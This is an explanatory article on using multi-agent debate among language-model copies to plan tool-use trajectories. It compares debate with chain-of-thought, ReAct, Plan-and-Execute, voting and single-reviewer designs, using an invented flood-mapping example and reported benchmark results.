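# Multi-agent debate for choosing tool-use trajectories

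## Tool-use trajectories, single-agent planners and the debate protocol in outline

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model work on the same question. Each copy answers alone, then reads the other answers, comments on them and revises its own, usually over a few rounds. Researchers introduced this form of debate in 2023 for arithmetic and factual questions. More recently, some have used it to plan which of the available software tools an AI system should call for a given task, and in what order.

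### Tools, agents and trajectories

A language model by itself only produces text. To fetch a satellite image or look something up in a database, it needs a *tool*, a piece of software that it can request by name. Each tool comes with a short description and a list of parameters, the inputs that the caller supplies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism*, assembled a catalogue of about a hundred tools for analysing satellite images. One of them, `download_satellite_imagery`, takes a satellite, a region and a range of dates. Another, `cloud_mask_removal`, takes an image file and a threshold for cloud cover, which defaults to 0.3.

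*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) uses the word *agent* for a system that combines a language model's reasoning with the ability to call tools like these. In practice, an ordinary program puts the task and the tool catalogue into the model's input, runs whatever call the model writes, and adds the result to the input for the next step.

A *tool-use trajectory* is the ordered list of tools that an agent plans to call, or has called, to solve a task. The simplest version contains only the tools' names, for example a tool to download imagery, one to correct it and one to find the water. A fuller version adds arguments, the values passed to each tool's parameters, so the download step also specifies the satellite, region and dates. The trajectory of an executed run also includes what each call returned.

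Debaters can catch only the mistakes that show up in what they exchange. ToolScan (Kokane and colleagues, 2024), cited in a review by Albayaydh and colleagues, sorts tool-use errors into seven types. Three of these are errors in a tool's arguments (wrong values, names or data types), which a list of tool names can't show. Argument errors are common enough to matter. When a user leaves out something that a tool needs, models tend to fill in a plausible value rather than ask, according to the NoisyToolBench experiments in the same review.

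In Li and colleagues' experiments, each debater starts with a short plan in prose and a trajectory that lists tool names without arguments. The prose can mention a date or a region, but the list has no place for one. For example, one test question asks how far the shoreline of Mykonos retreated between January 2021 and January 2022, and one planner's answer downloads imagery twice and corrects its geometry twice. This could be a sensible plan to use one image for each January, but without dates the repeated steps look redundant. The benchmark's own answer lists each step once.

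### An example: roads under water

The following example is invented, and no experiment has used it. After a river floods, an official asks which roads in the district were under water the next day. The agent has eight tools.

| Tool | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `download_imagery` | the district and two dates | one image from before the flood and one from after |
| `correct_geometry` | both images | the images, aligned to the same map |
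| `mask_clouds` | both images | the images, with clouds and their shadows blanked out |
| `segment_water` | the later image, aligned and masked | a map layer of water |
| `detect_roads` | the earlier image, aligned and masked | a map layer of roads |
| `overlay_layers` | the water layer and the road layer | the stretches of road that lie in water |
| `web_search` | a query | web pages |
| `write_report` | any results | a formatted document |

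The roads come from the earlier image because the flood hides them in the later one. The task needs the first six tools. The other two are available but unnecessary because the overlay already gives the official the list of roads they want, and the task doesn't require a web page. Most of these tools have close counterparts in Li and colleagues' catalogue, though it has no overlay tool.

A *prerequisite* is a tool that must run before another can give a valid result. Here the download is a prerequisite for every other tool. Geometric correction and cloud masking must come next, in either order, followed by `segment_water` and `detect_roads`, also in either order, and then the overlay. Six tools can be ordered in 6! = 720 ways, and these rules allow 2 × 2 = 4 of them. A benchmark that stores a single *reference trajectory* for each task, the sequence it treats as correct, includes only one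 of the four valid orders.

### How plans go wrong

Current models are good at picking one tool for one request. In their review, Albayaydh and colleagues count this among the clearest improvements in the field, but they also find that models perform much worse when a task needs a sequence of calls that depend on one another, and that failure rates rise with the size and variety of the catalogue. The studies they review run from 2023 to 2026, so some of the figures describe models that have long since been replaced. The number of possible sequences, however, does not depend on the model. A catalogue of a hundred tools allows more than 850 billion ordered lists of six different tools. A model writes a list that looks right given the tools' names and descriptions, without searching through the alternatives, and that list may not work.

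Missing prerequisites are the clearest case. One of Li and colleagues' questions asks about disease in corn, soybean and wheat fields near Los Angeles. The reference trajectory uses eleven tools, mostly to obtain and prepare imagery. One planner returned only `monitor_crop_health` and `detect_plant_diseases`. These are the right analyses, but both take an image file as input, and no step in the plan supplies one.

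That plan would at least fail visibly, but if a plan for the flood task leaves out `mask_clouds`, every later tool may still run. A cloud's shadow can look like open water in a satellite image, so the overlay may mark dry roads as flooded without any error message. Because running the tools may not expose this mistake, somebody has to notice that the plan is missing a step.

The order of tool calls matters for similar reasons. Another question is how field size and vegetation health relate to predicted crop yield. The debate produced a plan that put correlation and linear regression before `predict_crop_yield`, so the statistics would have run before the yield figures existed.

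Models also name tools that don't exist. For a question about the trend in coastal erosion along a stretch of shoreline, one planner called `segment_coastal_erosion`, and the debate's plan ended with `temporal_analysis`. Neither is in the catalogue, although `assess_coastal_erosion` is. A third plan for the same question had "I will download the dataset for analysis" in place of a tool name.

Needless steps are harder to judge. Some are obvious, such as the call to `detect_military_facilities` in one of those erosion plans. Whether others are needless depends on how far one trusts the reference. For a question about land lost at Miramar Beach in California, the reference has four tools, while EarthAgent, Li and colleagues' own planner, listed sixteen. Many of those are unnecessary, but the reference includes `assess_coastal_erosion`, which takes a "before" image and an "after" image, and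 has no step that downloads either. Unless the user already has the images, the task requires a download that would count as needless against this reference.

### Planning with a single agent

A debate among several agents has to justify itself against one agent working alone, and the usual comparisons are with chain-of-thought, ReAct and Plan-and-Execute.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With eight examples, PaLM 540B, a large Google model, reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Li and colleagues use a simpler version without worked examples. Their prompt gives the question and the catalogue, tells the model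 to think step by step, and asks for one line per step with a thought and a tool name. On the flood task, the model would write its whole plan in one response, from the download to the overlay, without seeing an image.

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", puts the tools inside the loop. The model writes a thought, makes one call, reads what comes back (the *observation*) and then writes its next thought. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, describe the agent at step *t* as choosing an action from its context

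$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. Their change was to let the agent choose a piece of text as well as a tool call. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It simply joins the context, where the next decision can draw on it. On the flood task, a ReAct agent could discover that cloud covers most of the later image, and download one from another satellite before going on.

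Yao and colleagues tested the ReAct loop with real calls to Wikipedia. ReAct did better than chain-of-thought at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly worse on questions that combine facts from several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). They read fifty failures of each method on the multi-article questions. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain-of-thought's, and it included an error specific to ReAct, in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, most agents in 2026 are still built on ReAct's loop.

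In Plan-and-Execute, the model writes the complete plan before the program carries it out. Li and colleagues trace the idea to *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023), whose prompt asks a model to "devise a plan" for a problem and then "carry out the plan". In Li and colleagues' version for tools, the plan is a list of calls with arguments, and nothing revises it once execution starts. The model considers the whole task when it plans, whereas ReAct picks one step at a time. The drawback on the flood task is that the plan fixes every later step before anyone finds out about the clouds.

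These differences shrink in Li and colleagues' experiments because they score only the plans and don't run the tools. Plan-and-Execute never executes its plan, so it differs from chain-of-thought mostly in the format of its answer. ReAct is affected more, because the model has to invent its observations. A separate prompt instructs it to "fully imagine" what each tool returned and adds that the result should help to solve the problem, so the model is unlikely to imagine an unhelpful result such as a cloudy image. This ReAct agent therefore lacks the outside information that helped in the Wikipedia experiments, and its scores are weak evidence about ReAct agents that actually run their tools.

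### From arithmetic to tool plans

The debate procedure comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, for two rounds. On arithmetic expressions with six numbers, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among several copies 69.0%, and the debate 81.8%. On grade-school maths the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. With a hundred problems in each test, the arithmetic gain over voting is clear, but the four-point gain on grade-school maths is within the margin of error. Debate also beat a single copy on factual tasks, raising accuracy from 66.0% to 73.8% on biographies of computer scientists and from 63.9% to 71.1% on multiple-choice exam questions, but these tests did not include a majority vote for comparison.

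These are early results on a model that is now very old, and debate required more responses than the alternatives, at least six per problem compared with three for a vote among three copies. The debates themselves are still of interest. Du and colleagues found cases in which every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, which no vote over the opening answers could have done. They also found debates in which the copies settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

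The method shares its name with a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in which AI systems argue before a human judge to check whether powerful systems are safe. In Du and colleagues' version, no human takes part and the aim is a better answer.

Tool plans look promising for this kind of exchange because they have several parts. On the flood task, one debater may include the cloud masking but forget the overlay, while another does the reverse, and each could fix its own plan by reading the other's. Agreement is harder to define for plans than for numerical answers. Two copies that both answer 595 agree, but two sensible plans for the same task may differ in length, order or a single optional step. Du and colleagues could let the copies talk until they converged on a number, while Li and colleagues added a judge.

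Their adaptation, published in November 2025, has four stages. In the opening round, three debaters each receive the question and the full tool catalogue, and each writes a short plan and a list of tool names without seeing the others' work. Critique follows: every debater reads the earlier answers and comments on their strengths and weaknesses. In the same response, each debater then revises its own list, and critique and revision together run for two rounds. Finally a judge, another call to the model, reads the debate and writes the final trajectory. In symbols, debater *i* starts from an answer that depends on the problem alone, $A_{i,0} = f_i^{(0)}(\text{Problem})$, and in each later round *r* produces

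$$A_{i,r} = f_i^{(r)}(A_{i,r-1}, S_{r-1}),$$

where $S_{r-1}$ is the set of all the debaters' answers from the round before. Each *f* is simply the model responding to that round's prompt. Three opening answers, six revisions and one judgment make ten model calls for a single list of tool names. Chain-of-thought and Plan-and-Execute get theirs from one call each, which complicates any reading of debate's higher scores on Li and colleagues' benchmark.

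## Independent first answers

The opening round supplies the plans that the debaters later criticise and combine. In Li and colleagues' version, all three debaters get the same prompt, which introduces a multi-agent debate and includes instructions to think independently and answer "without seeing other agents' responses". Each debater returns a written plan and a list of tool names, choosing the list's length based on the problem's difficulty. The prompt doesn't require debaters to explain why a tool is on the list or what has to run before it, so a debater can leave out a prerequisite without having considered it.

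Each debater's opening answer, $A_{i,0} = f_i^{(0)}(\text{Problem})$, is computed from the problem alone. The program leaves the other debaters' answers out of the input, so the debaters would be isolated even without the instruction to think independently.

Isolation is a weaker condition than statistical independence, which requires that a mistake in one draft not change the probability of the same mistake in another. The subscript on *f* allows for three different debaters, but in Li and colleagues' main experiment all three are GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with identical prompts. Their drafts differ only because of randomness in the model's word choice. If GPT-4o-mini tends to fail to account for cloud shadows that look like water, all three copies share that tendency.

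### What three drafts can add

Suppose a task needs cloud masking and each of three drafts includes it with probability 0.4. If the drafts are statistically independent, all three omit it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so at least one includes it with probability 0.784. A majority (two or three drafts) includes it with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. The table shows other cases.

| Chance that one draft includes the tool | How the drafts relate | At least one of three includes it | A majority includes it |
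|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | independent | 0.784 | 0.352 |
| 0.4 | identical half the time, otherwise independent | 0.592 | 0.376 |
| 0.4 | always identical | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | independent | 0.973 | 0.784 |
| 0.2 | independent | 0.488 | 0.104 |

A majority vote amplifies the model's existing tendencies. It makes a needed tool more likely to be included if most drafts include it, and less likely if most drafts omit it. Pooling, which keeps every tool that appears in any draft, makes inclusion more likely in both cases, but it also keeps tools that were included by mistake. If the tool in the last row is unnecessary, pooling includes it almost half the time and voting about a tenth of the time.

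In *TUMIX*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use *coverage* to mean the chance that at least one answer is right. If the answers are independent and answer $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, coverage is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. Positive correlation between the answers lowers it.

The figure of 0.4 is realistic. On GeoPlan-bench, Li and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's chain-of-thought plans contained 40% of the essential tools on average. But a model would have the same average if it included half of the essential tools with probability 0.8 and never included the other half. Three independent drafts would then cover only 49.6% of the essential tools instead of 78.4%, because extra drafts can't recover tools that the model never proposes.

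### Three drafts for the flood task

Suppose three debaters write the following plans for the flooded roads. Like the task itself, the drafts are invented.

| Tool | Debater 1 | Debater 2 | Debater 3 | Drafts with it | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `download_imagery` | yes | yes | yes | 3 | yes |
| `correct_geometry` | | yes | | 1 | yes |
| `mask_clouds` | | | yes | 1 | yes |
| `segment_water` | yes | yes | yes | 3 | yes |
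| `detect_roads` | yes | | yes | 2 | yes |
| `overlay_layers` | yes | yes | | 2 | yes |
| `web_search` | | | yes | 1 | no |
| `write_report` | | yes | | 1 | no |

Debater 1 lists the download, water layer, road layer and overlay, in that order. Debater 2 lists the download, geometric correction, water layer, overlay and report, so it would overlay a road layer that no step has produced. Debater 3 starts with a web search, followed by the download, cloud masking, water layer and road layer, but stops before comparing the two layers. None of these plans is complete, so picking the best one would not be enough.

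A majority vote on each tool returns exactly debater 1's plan. It drops both corrections, because only one debater thought of each. Pooling keeps all six necessary tools but adds the needless web search and report. No other voting threshold would do better, since the two corrections and the two needless tools have one vote each. To tell them apart, the debaters have to consider what the tools do, which is the purpose of the later rounds.

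In this small example, the pool is the entire catalogue, which every debater already had in its prompt, so the tool names add nothing new. The other debaters gain a plan that uses `mask_clouds` and perhaps a sentence explaining why. If the catalogue had a hundred tools, the pool would also be a useful shortlist.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap between pooling and voting on a benchmark of legal questions given to fifteen models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen answers can cover most of the options on a multiple-choice test, much as the flood drafts cover the whole catalogue, so the 98.4% is a generous upper limit for pooling, but this doesn't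 affect the voting result.

### Repeated drafts from one model

The simplest way to get different drafts is to sample the same model several times. At each step a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score $z_k$, and picks token *k* with probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

*T* is the *temperature*. Suppose each tool name is a single token and, after the download, the model chooses `segment_water` with probability 0.9 and `correct_geometry` with probability 0.1 at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2 changes these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, and lowering it to 0.5 makes them roughly 0.99 and 0.01. A higher temperature therefore makes the model more likely to choose both neglected tools and bad ones.

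*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much tool sequences vary at temperature 1. Six models each ran nineteen office tasks ten times, with ten simulated tools for email, calendars, contacts and similar functions. Yagubyan compared two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from 1, so identical lists score 1. The average was 0.87, and GPT-4o-mini, the model in Li and colleagues' debates, scored 0.90. Its ten runs of each task contained only 1.8 different sequences on average, so any three of those runs can't contain more than 1.8 on average.

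By the same measure, the three flood drafts average 0.33. They are far more varied than anything Yagubyan found, so an actual debate between copies of one model may start with two or three nearly identical plans. But GeoPlan-bench allows more variety, because its catalogue is about ten times larger and some of its reference trajectories contain more than ten tools, while Yagubyan's hardest tasks took three calls on average.

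In the same data, 90.2% of runs were correct on tasks where a model's tool sequences were very similar (0.90 or above), compared with 61.2% on the rest. This is somewhat encouraging for debate, because drafts tend to differ more on the tasks where the model is more likely to fail, and a second opinion is most useful on those tasks. The arguments passed to the tools varied more than the tool names did, but this variation did not predict failure. A debate that exchanges only tool names may therefore lose less than expected, at least on simple office tasks.

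Agents can take different sequences of actions and still make the same mistake. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran ReAct agents on four models, ten times each, on 200 questions that required searching for and retrieving several articles. The agents averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences per ten runs, depending on the model, yet a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that send the agent down the same wrong path each time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% of the errors were on questions where the ten runs followed at most two different sequences. For Llama 3.1 70B, the most varied model, the share was 25%, and Llama gained the most from voting. Mehta measured variation in tool use, but accuracy only in the answers to the questions.

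### Drafts from different models

Using different models for the three debaters should make them less likely to make the same mistakes. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) reports the closest test of this with working tools. Its agents used code and web tools on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web and reading files. The table shows how often at least one run succeeded.

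| Runs | At least one success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, once | 55.76% |
| GPT-4.1, twice | 60.49% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 | 64.24% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 | 64.24% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.42% |
| GPT-4.1, four times | 69.14% |
| All four models, once each | 74.55% |

Mixing models helped even though the other three were individually weaker than GPT-4.1, with success rates between 41.82% and 50.30%. The gain of about five points for four runs is roughly nine tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. On the hardest level of GAIA, replacing the second GPT-4.1 run with Claude 3.5 lowered the figure from 42.31% to 30.77%, though that level has few tasks.

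All of these figures are far lower than they would be if the runs were independent. If GPT-4.1 had a 55.76% chance of success on every task and its runs were independent, at least one of four runs would succeed about 96% of the time. The same calculation for the four different models gives 93%. Some tasks are hard for all of them. A success in the pool is useful only if someone can identify it. Over four GPT-4.1 runs, a vote was right 56.8% of the time, hardly better than a single run, while a model that compared the candidates side by side reached 63.03%.

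Other studies confirm that different companies' models make similar mistakes. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found an extreme case in which a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If that pattern continues, mixing today's best models will produce less variety than mixing the older ones in these experiments.

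When models debate, a weak partner can also do harm, though the evidence here comes from questions and puzzles, not tool plans. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) paired small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the mixed team did worse than the better of the two same-model teams in six of eight comparisons. On a set of hard maths problems, Qwen debating with Llama got 33.7% right, while a team of Qwen copies got 58.8%. But on the same problems, Llama and Ministral together got 62.0%, while their same-model teams got 39.3% and 20.7%. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also mixed small models and found no improvement in most cases.

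Stronger models give a slightly more favourable result. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested teams on logic puzzles in which each character tells the truth, lies or may do either. A team of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini did modestly but consistently better than three copies of GPT-5 nano. Part of this gain may come from the added models' ability rather than from the team's variety. Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest member sets the limit on what a team can do.

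Using different models also doesn't guarantee that a debate will produce varied results. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting on creative tasks, using five model families. On one set of practical problems, debate raised the quality score from 78.8 to 84.1 but lowered diversity across separate sessions from 2.89 to 2.63.

### Different methods and information

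Copies of one model can also start from different roles or methods. For the flood task, one debater could be responsible for the quality of the images and another for the final map, which would give the first an obvious reason to list both corrections. Li, Duan and colleagues tested a debate method called DMAD, in which three copies reasoned differently: one used chain-of-thought, one thought of a general principle first, and one wrote a program. On text questions, DMAD scored below ordinary debate with all five models tested. GPT-4o-mini, for example, averaged 64.9% with DMAD and 68.7% with ordinary debate. The reasoning styles may not fully explain the difference, because the two methods also used different numbers of rounds. On questions with images, DMAD was among the best methods.

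Chen and colleagues had more success by varying the tools. They built fifteen agents from one model, some of which reasoned only in text while others ran code, searched the web or did both. They compared rounds of fifteen answers from one strong design, from three strong designs answering five times each, and from all fifteen designs answering once each. On two sets of expert-level exam questions, both coverage and average accuracy rose with the number of designs. In a separate comparison, a group with access to both code and search beat groups with only one of them, although the agents in each group started with about the same accuracy.

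The difference from DMAD may be that a web search or a program's output gives an agent new information, while a new style of reasoning adds nothing to what the model already knew. Li and colleagues' debaters all work from the same question and catalogue. If one of them also had a report on cloud cover in the later flood image, it would be much more likely to propose `mask_clouds`, and its draft would give the others a reason to agree.

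Increasing coverage doesn't solve the problem of choosing the right answer. When Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, the harder of the two sets, at least one agent found the right answer on 65% or more of the questions, but final accuracy levelled off at about 34%.

### Choosing drafts because they differ

A debate can also select its opening answers for variety instead of taking whatever the model happens to produce. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives a formal argument for this. Let *S* be the number of distinct, informative answers in the opening pool, and $A_T$ the event that the debate ends on the right answer after round *T*. Then

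$$P(A_T) = \sum_s P(A_T \mid S = s)\, P(S = s).$$

If $P(A_T \mid S = s)$ never falls as *s* grows, and selecting for variety makes larger values of *S* more likely, then a debate that starts from drafts selected for variety is at least as likely to end on the right answer as one that starts from random drafts. The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, that another distinct answer never makes the debate less likely to end on the right answer.

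Wu and colleagues' puzzle debates offer some evidence that initial disagreement helps. When the opening answers had no clear majority, the final answers got about 8.5 percentage points more of the characters' roles right, after adjusting for opening accuracy, puzzle size and several other factors. This is a correlation across 745 debates, since the study didn't create the disagreement experimentally. DART, a debate system for tool-using agents, uses disagreement more directly, to determine which tools to call.

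Assuming that variety never hurts is less safe for tool plans than for puzzles with one right answer. A draft that adds variety may supply a missing prerequisite, but it may also propose an irrelevant tool, such as `detect_military_facilities` for a question about coastal erosion, which the debaters then have to argue about and remove.

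## Critique of proposed tool plans

Voting couldn't distinguish the omitted prerequisites in the flood drafts from the unnecessary tools, but a debater can explain why one tool should be kept and another dropped.

### What happens in a critique round

After the opening round, Li and colleagues' program calls each of the three debaters again with a longer prompt that contains the question, the tool catalogue, the debater's previous answer and the history of the debate. The prompt instructs the debater to "analyze the strengths and weaknesses of previous arguments" and to improve its own list of tools.

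The formula for this step is $A_{i,r} = f_i^{(r)}(A_{i,r-1}, S_{r-1})$. Debater *i*'s own previous answer enters twice, once directly and once as part of the set $S_{r-1}$. All three debaters work from the same set, so none can react to another's revision until the next round.

This timing limits what criticism can do. Debaters comment on each other's plans in the same response in which they revise their own, so they can't read the comments on their plans until the second round. In the first critique round, they improve their plans only by comparing them with the others. Only the second revision can respond to criticism, and comments written in that round reach only the judge.

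Combining critique and revision also makes it impossible to measure them separately. Suppose debater 1 adds `mask_clouds` after reading debater 3's plan for the flood task. The change may come from reasoning that cloud shadows can look like water, or from copying the tool's name, which would be conformity. The new list would be the same in both cases. Li and colleagues didn't run the same debate without comments, which would be necessary to measure what the comments contribute.

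### What a critique can check

The prompt leaves the debaters to decide what counts as a weakness. A tool plan can have several fairly concrete weaknesses, and the three flood drafts contain most of them.

| Question for the critic | Answer for the flood drafts |
|---|---|
| Does each tool get the input it needs? | No. `segment_water` needs an aligned and masked image. Draft 1 does neither correction, and drafts 2 and 3 do one each. Draft 2 also overlays a road layer that no step produces. |
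| Are the tools in a workable order? | Yes, but a revision could spoil this by adding `mask_clouds` after `segment_water`. |
| Are the arguments right? | The lists don't show the district or the dates. |
| Does the plan answer the whole question? | Draft 3 doesn't. It ends with a water layer and a road layer and never compares them. |
| Is any step unnecessary? | `web_search` in draft 3 and `write_report` in draft 2. |
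| Can any of the tools do the job? | Yes. If the official had asked how deep the water was, the answer would be no. |

A good critic of draft 1 would point out that it passes the raw download to two tools whose descriptions require a corrected image, which is a reason to add `correct_geometry` and `mask_clouds`. The critic could also object that `write_report` only reformats what the overlay already returned. With reasons like these, the debaters can assemble the correct six-tool plan even though none of them had proposed it.

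How easily a critic can notice a missing step depends on the catalogue. In the invented flood catalogue, the description of `segment_water` specifies an aligned and masked image, so a critic can cite that description. In Li and colleagues' catalogue, `detect_plant_diseases` only requires an image file, so a cloudy image is a valid input. A critic that compares inputs and outputs would notice a missing download there, but would need some knowledge of satellite images to notice missing cloud masking.

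A fixed checklist is another option, but it can't make exceptions the way a critic that reads the task can. Li and colleagues also tested AFlow, a system that automatically searches for a good series of prompts. One of the prompts it produced requires every plan to download imagery, correct its geometry, correct for the atmosphere and mask clouds, in that order, and to end with a formatting or reporting tool. On the flood task, rules like these would supply both missing corrections, but they would also force `write_report` into the plan. They would also add a download to the Miramar Beach task, whose reference trajectory has none.

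Debaters can easily overlook the last question in the table. Li and colleagues ask for a list of tools in their opening and judge prompts, without mentioning that none might fit. If all three debaters propose tools for an impossible request, they may spend the debate improving plans that can't work.

### How much checking debaters do

Agents that read one another's answers don't necessarily check them. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) ran five multi-agent systems on maths, general questions and code, using two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They had GPT-4o label each passage in the agents' messages as an answer, reasoning, verification, a reference to another agent's work, or a statement that the answer is unchanged. Verification meant retracing the reasoning to see whether it holds.

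Two of the five systems resemble Li and colleagues' debate, except that the agents settle on a result by consensus or vote. The agents mostly restated their reasoning and answers, and at most 10% of their messages contained verification on maths and about 1% or fewer on the other tasks. Another system gave two agents opposing positions and had a third moderate, and 30% to 44% of its messages contained verification.

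The instructions make a large difference to how much the debaters check the plans. Li and colleagues' prompt asks for strengths and weaknesses, which should produce more criticism than a bare request to revise. But it doesn't give the debaters opposing positions, and three copies of one model that start from similar plans may find little to object to.

More checking doesn't always improve the result. Chun and Ahmed deleted one type of passage at a time from the messages and reran the systems. In the system with opposing agents, deleting verification raised accuracy on code by 23 points with one version of Qwen and lowered it by 9 with the other. Deleting reasoning lowered maths accuracy by 16 to 19 points in a system whose agents had assigned roles, but made little difference in many other settings.

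Chun and Ahmed then required agents to include reasoning, verification and references to earlier messages, and sent back any response that left them out. With this requirement, systems solved an average of 4% to 30% of the problems they had failed both before and after the deletions, depending on the task and model. The rate reached 86% in one group of problems, but the system had solved those before the deletions. Because Chun and Ahmed applied the requirement only to failures, they couldn't observe whether it would also turn right answers into wrong ones.

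### One reviewer for each tool call

In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) counted both kinds of change for tool calls. Their system, developed at Apple, has a single reviewer and no debate. GPT-4o proposes a call, and a second model reads it before it runs. An early objection is valuable because some calls are hard to undo, such as deleting an alarm the user wanted to change.

They compared three designs. In *progressive feedback*, the reviewer sends its objection to the agent, which revises the call, until the reviewer finds no error or the limit is reached. In *selection*, the agent writes several candidate calls at different temperatures and the reviewer picks one. In *grading*, the agent also writes several candidates, but the reviewer scores each from 0 to 1 and the highest score wins. Feedback is the closest to a critique round, since it is the only design that can lead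 to a call that wasn't among the original candidates.

The tests used two benchmarks. BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, consists of single requests. Most have a suitable tool, but one category contains requests that no available tool can handle, so the correct response is to call none. τ²-Bench consists of longer customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's policies. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on the curated part of BFCL and of successful conversations on τ²-Bench. GPT-4o is both agent and reviewer, with up to five rounds of feedback or five candidates. The basic prompt only tells the reviewer to judge whether the response is correct, while the detailed prompts contain criteria written for each benchmark.

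| Design and reviewer prompt | BFCL, a tool fits | BFCL, no tool fits | τ² airline | τ² retail | τ² telecom | τ² average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 90.9 | 84.9 | 42.0 | 62.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 |
| Feedback, basic | 91.4 | 89.6 | 40.7 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Feedback, detailed | 91.5 | 84.6 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 52.9 |
| Selection, basic | 91.4 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 61.1 | 38.0 | 47.3 |
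| Selection, detailed | 91.8 | 85.4 | 48.0 | 61.4 | 48.2 | 52.5 |
| Grading, basic | 91.3 | 85.8 | 47.3 | 60.5 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Grading, detailed | 91.4 | 85.8 | 46.7 | 65.8 | 48.8 | 53.8 |

Feedback with the basic prompt gave the best result on τ²-Bench, raising success from 48.7% to 55.8%. The reviewer was the same model as the agent, which is encouraging for debates among copies of one model. But the whole gain came from the telecom conversations, where success rose by 22.8 points. Success fell slightly in both airline and retail, averaging 51.7% across the two, compared with 52.5% for no reviewer and 56.3% for grading with the detailed prompt. Ta and colleagues don't explain why telecom is so different, so it's hard to predict which other tasks would benefit.

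The failure analysis gives some idea of what the reviewer catches. In one airline conversation, the reviewer objected when the agent called `book_flight` without first calling `check_availability`, which the airline's policy requires. This is a missing prerequisite, like looking for water before masking the clouds. Policy violations made up 31% of failures without a reviewer and 18% with one.

These percentages are shares of a total that also changed. If they apply to the best feedback run, policy violations fell from about 16% of all conversations to 8%, and errors from ignoring the context fell from about 12% to 7%. Wrong tools stayed at about 10% and wrong arguments at about 8%. In that case, the reviewer was good at catching skipped required steps and ignored context, but it hardly reduced the number of badly chosen tools.

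### Objections to correct calls

On BFCL, the reviewer also often rejected a valid call as incomplete because the response contained no result for the user, although no result could exist until the program had run the call. This led to needless revision in 23% of cases. The share fell to 8% after Ta and colleagues added an instruction that a response with only a tool call is complete. A similar problem came back on τ²-Bench, where failures that they call "over-verbalization" rose from 10% to 27% of the total.

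Debaters could easily make the same mistake with a plan. A critic might reject the flood plan because it doesn't list the flooded roads, though nobody can know those until the tools have run. It might also ask for a final report because a finished analysis usually has one.

Ta and colleagues judge a reviewer by how often it corrects a wrong call and how often it spoils a correct one. They report that their best reviewer on BFCL, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, corrected 36.8% of wrong calls and spoiled 11.7% of correct ones. GPT-4o, given the same detailed prompt, corrected 34.9% and spoiled 12.9%.

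A ratio of three corrections to one spoiled call sounds clearly worthwhile, but the two percentages have different bases. Let *p* be the share of calls that are right before the review, *h* the share of wrong calls that the reviewer corrects, and *m* the share of right calls that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)h,$$

which is higher than *p* only if $p < h/(h+m)$. With *h* = 0.368 and *m* = 0.117, the threshold is about 0.76. An agent that is already right more than 76% of the time would lose accuracy by listening to this reviewer.

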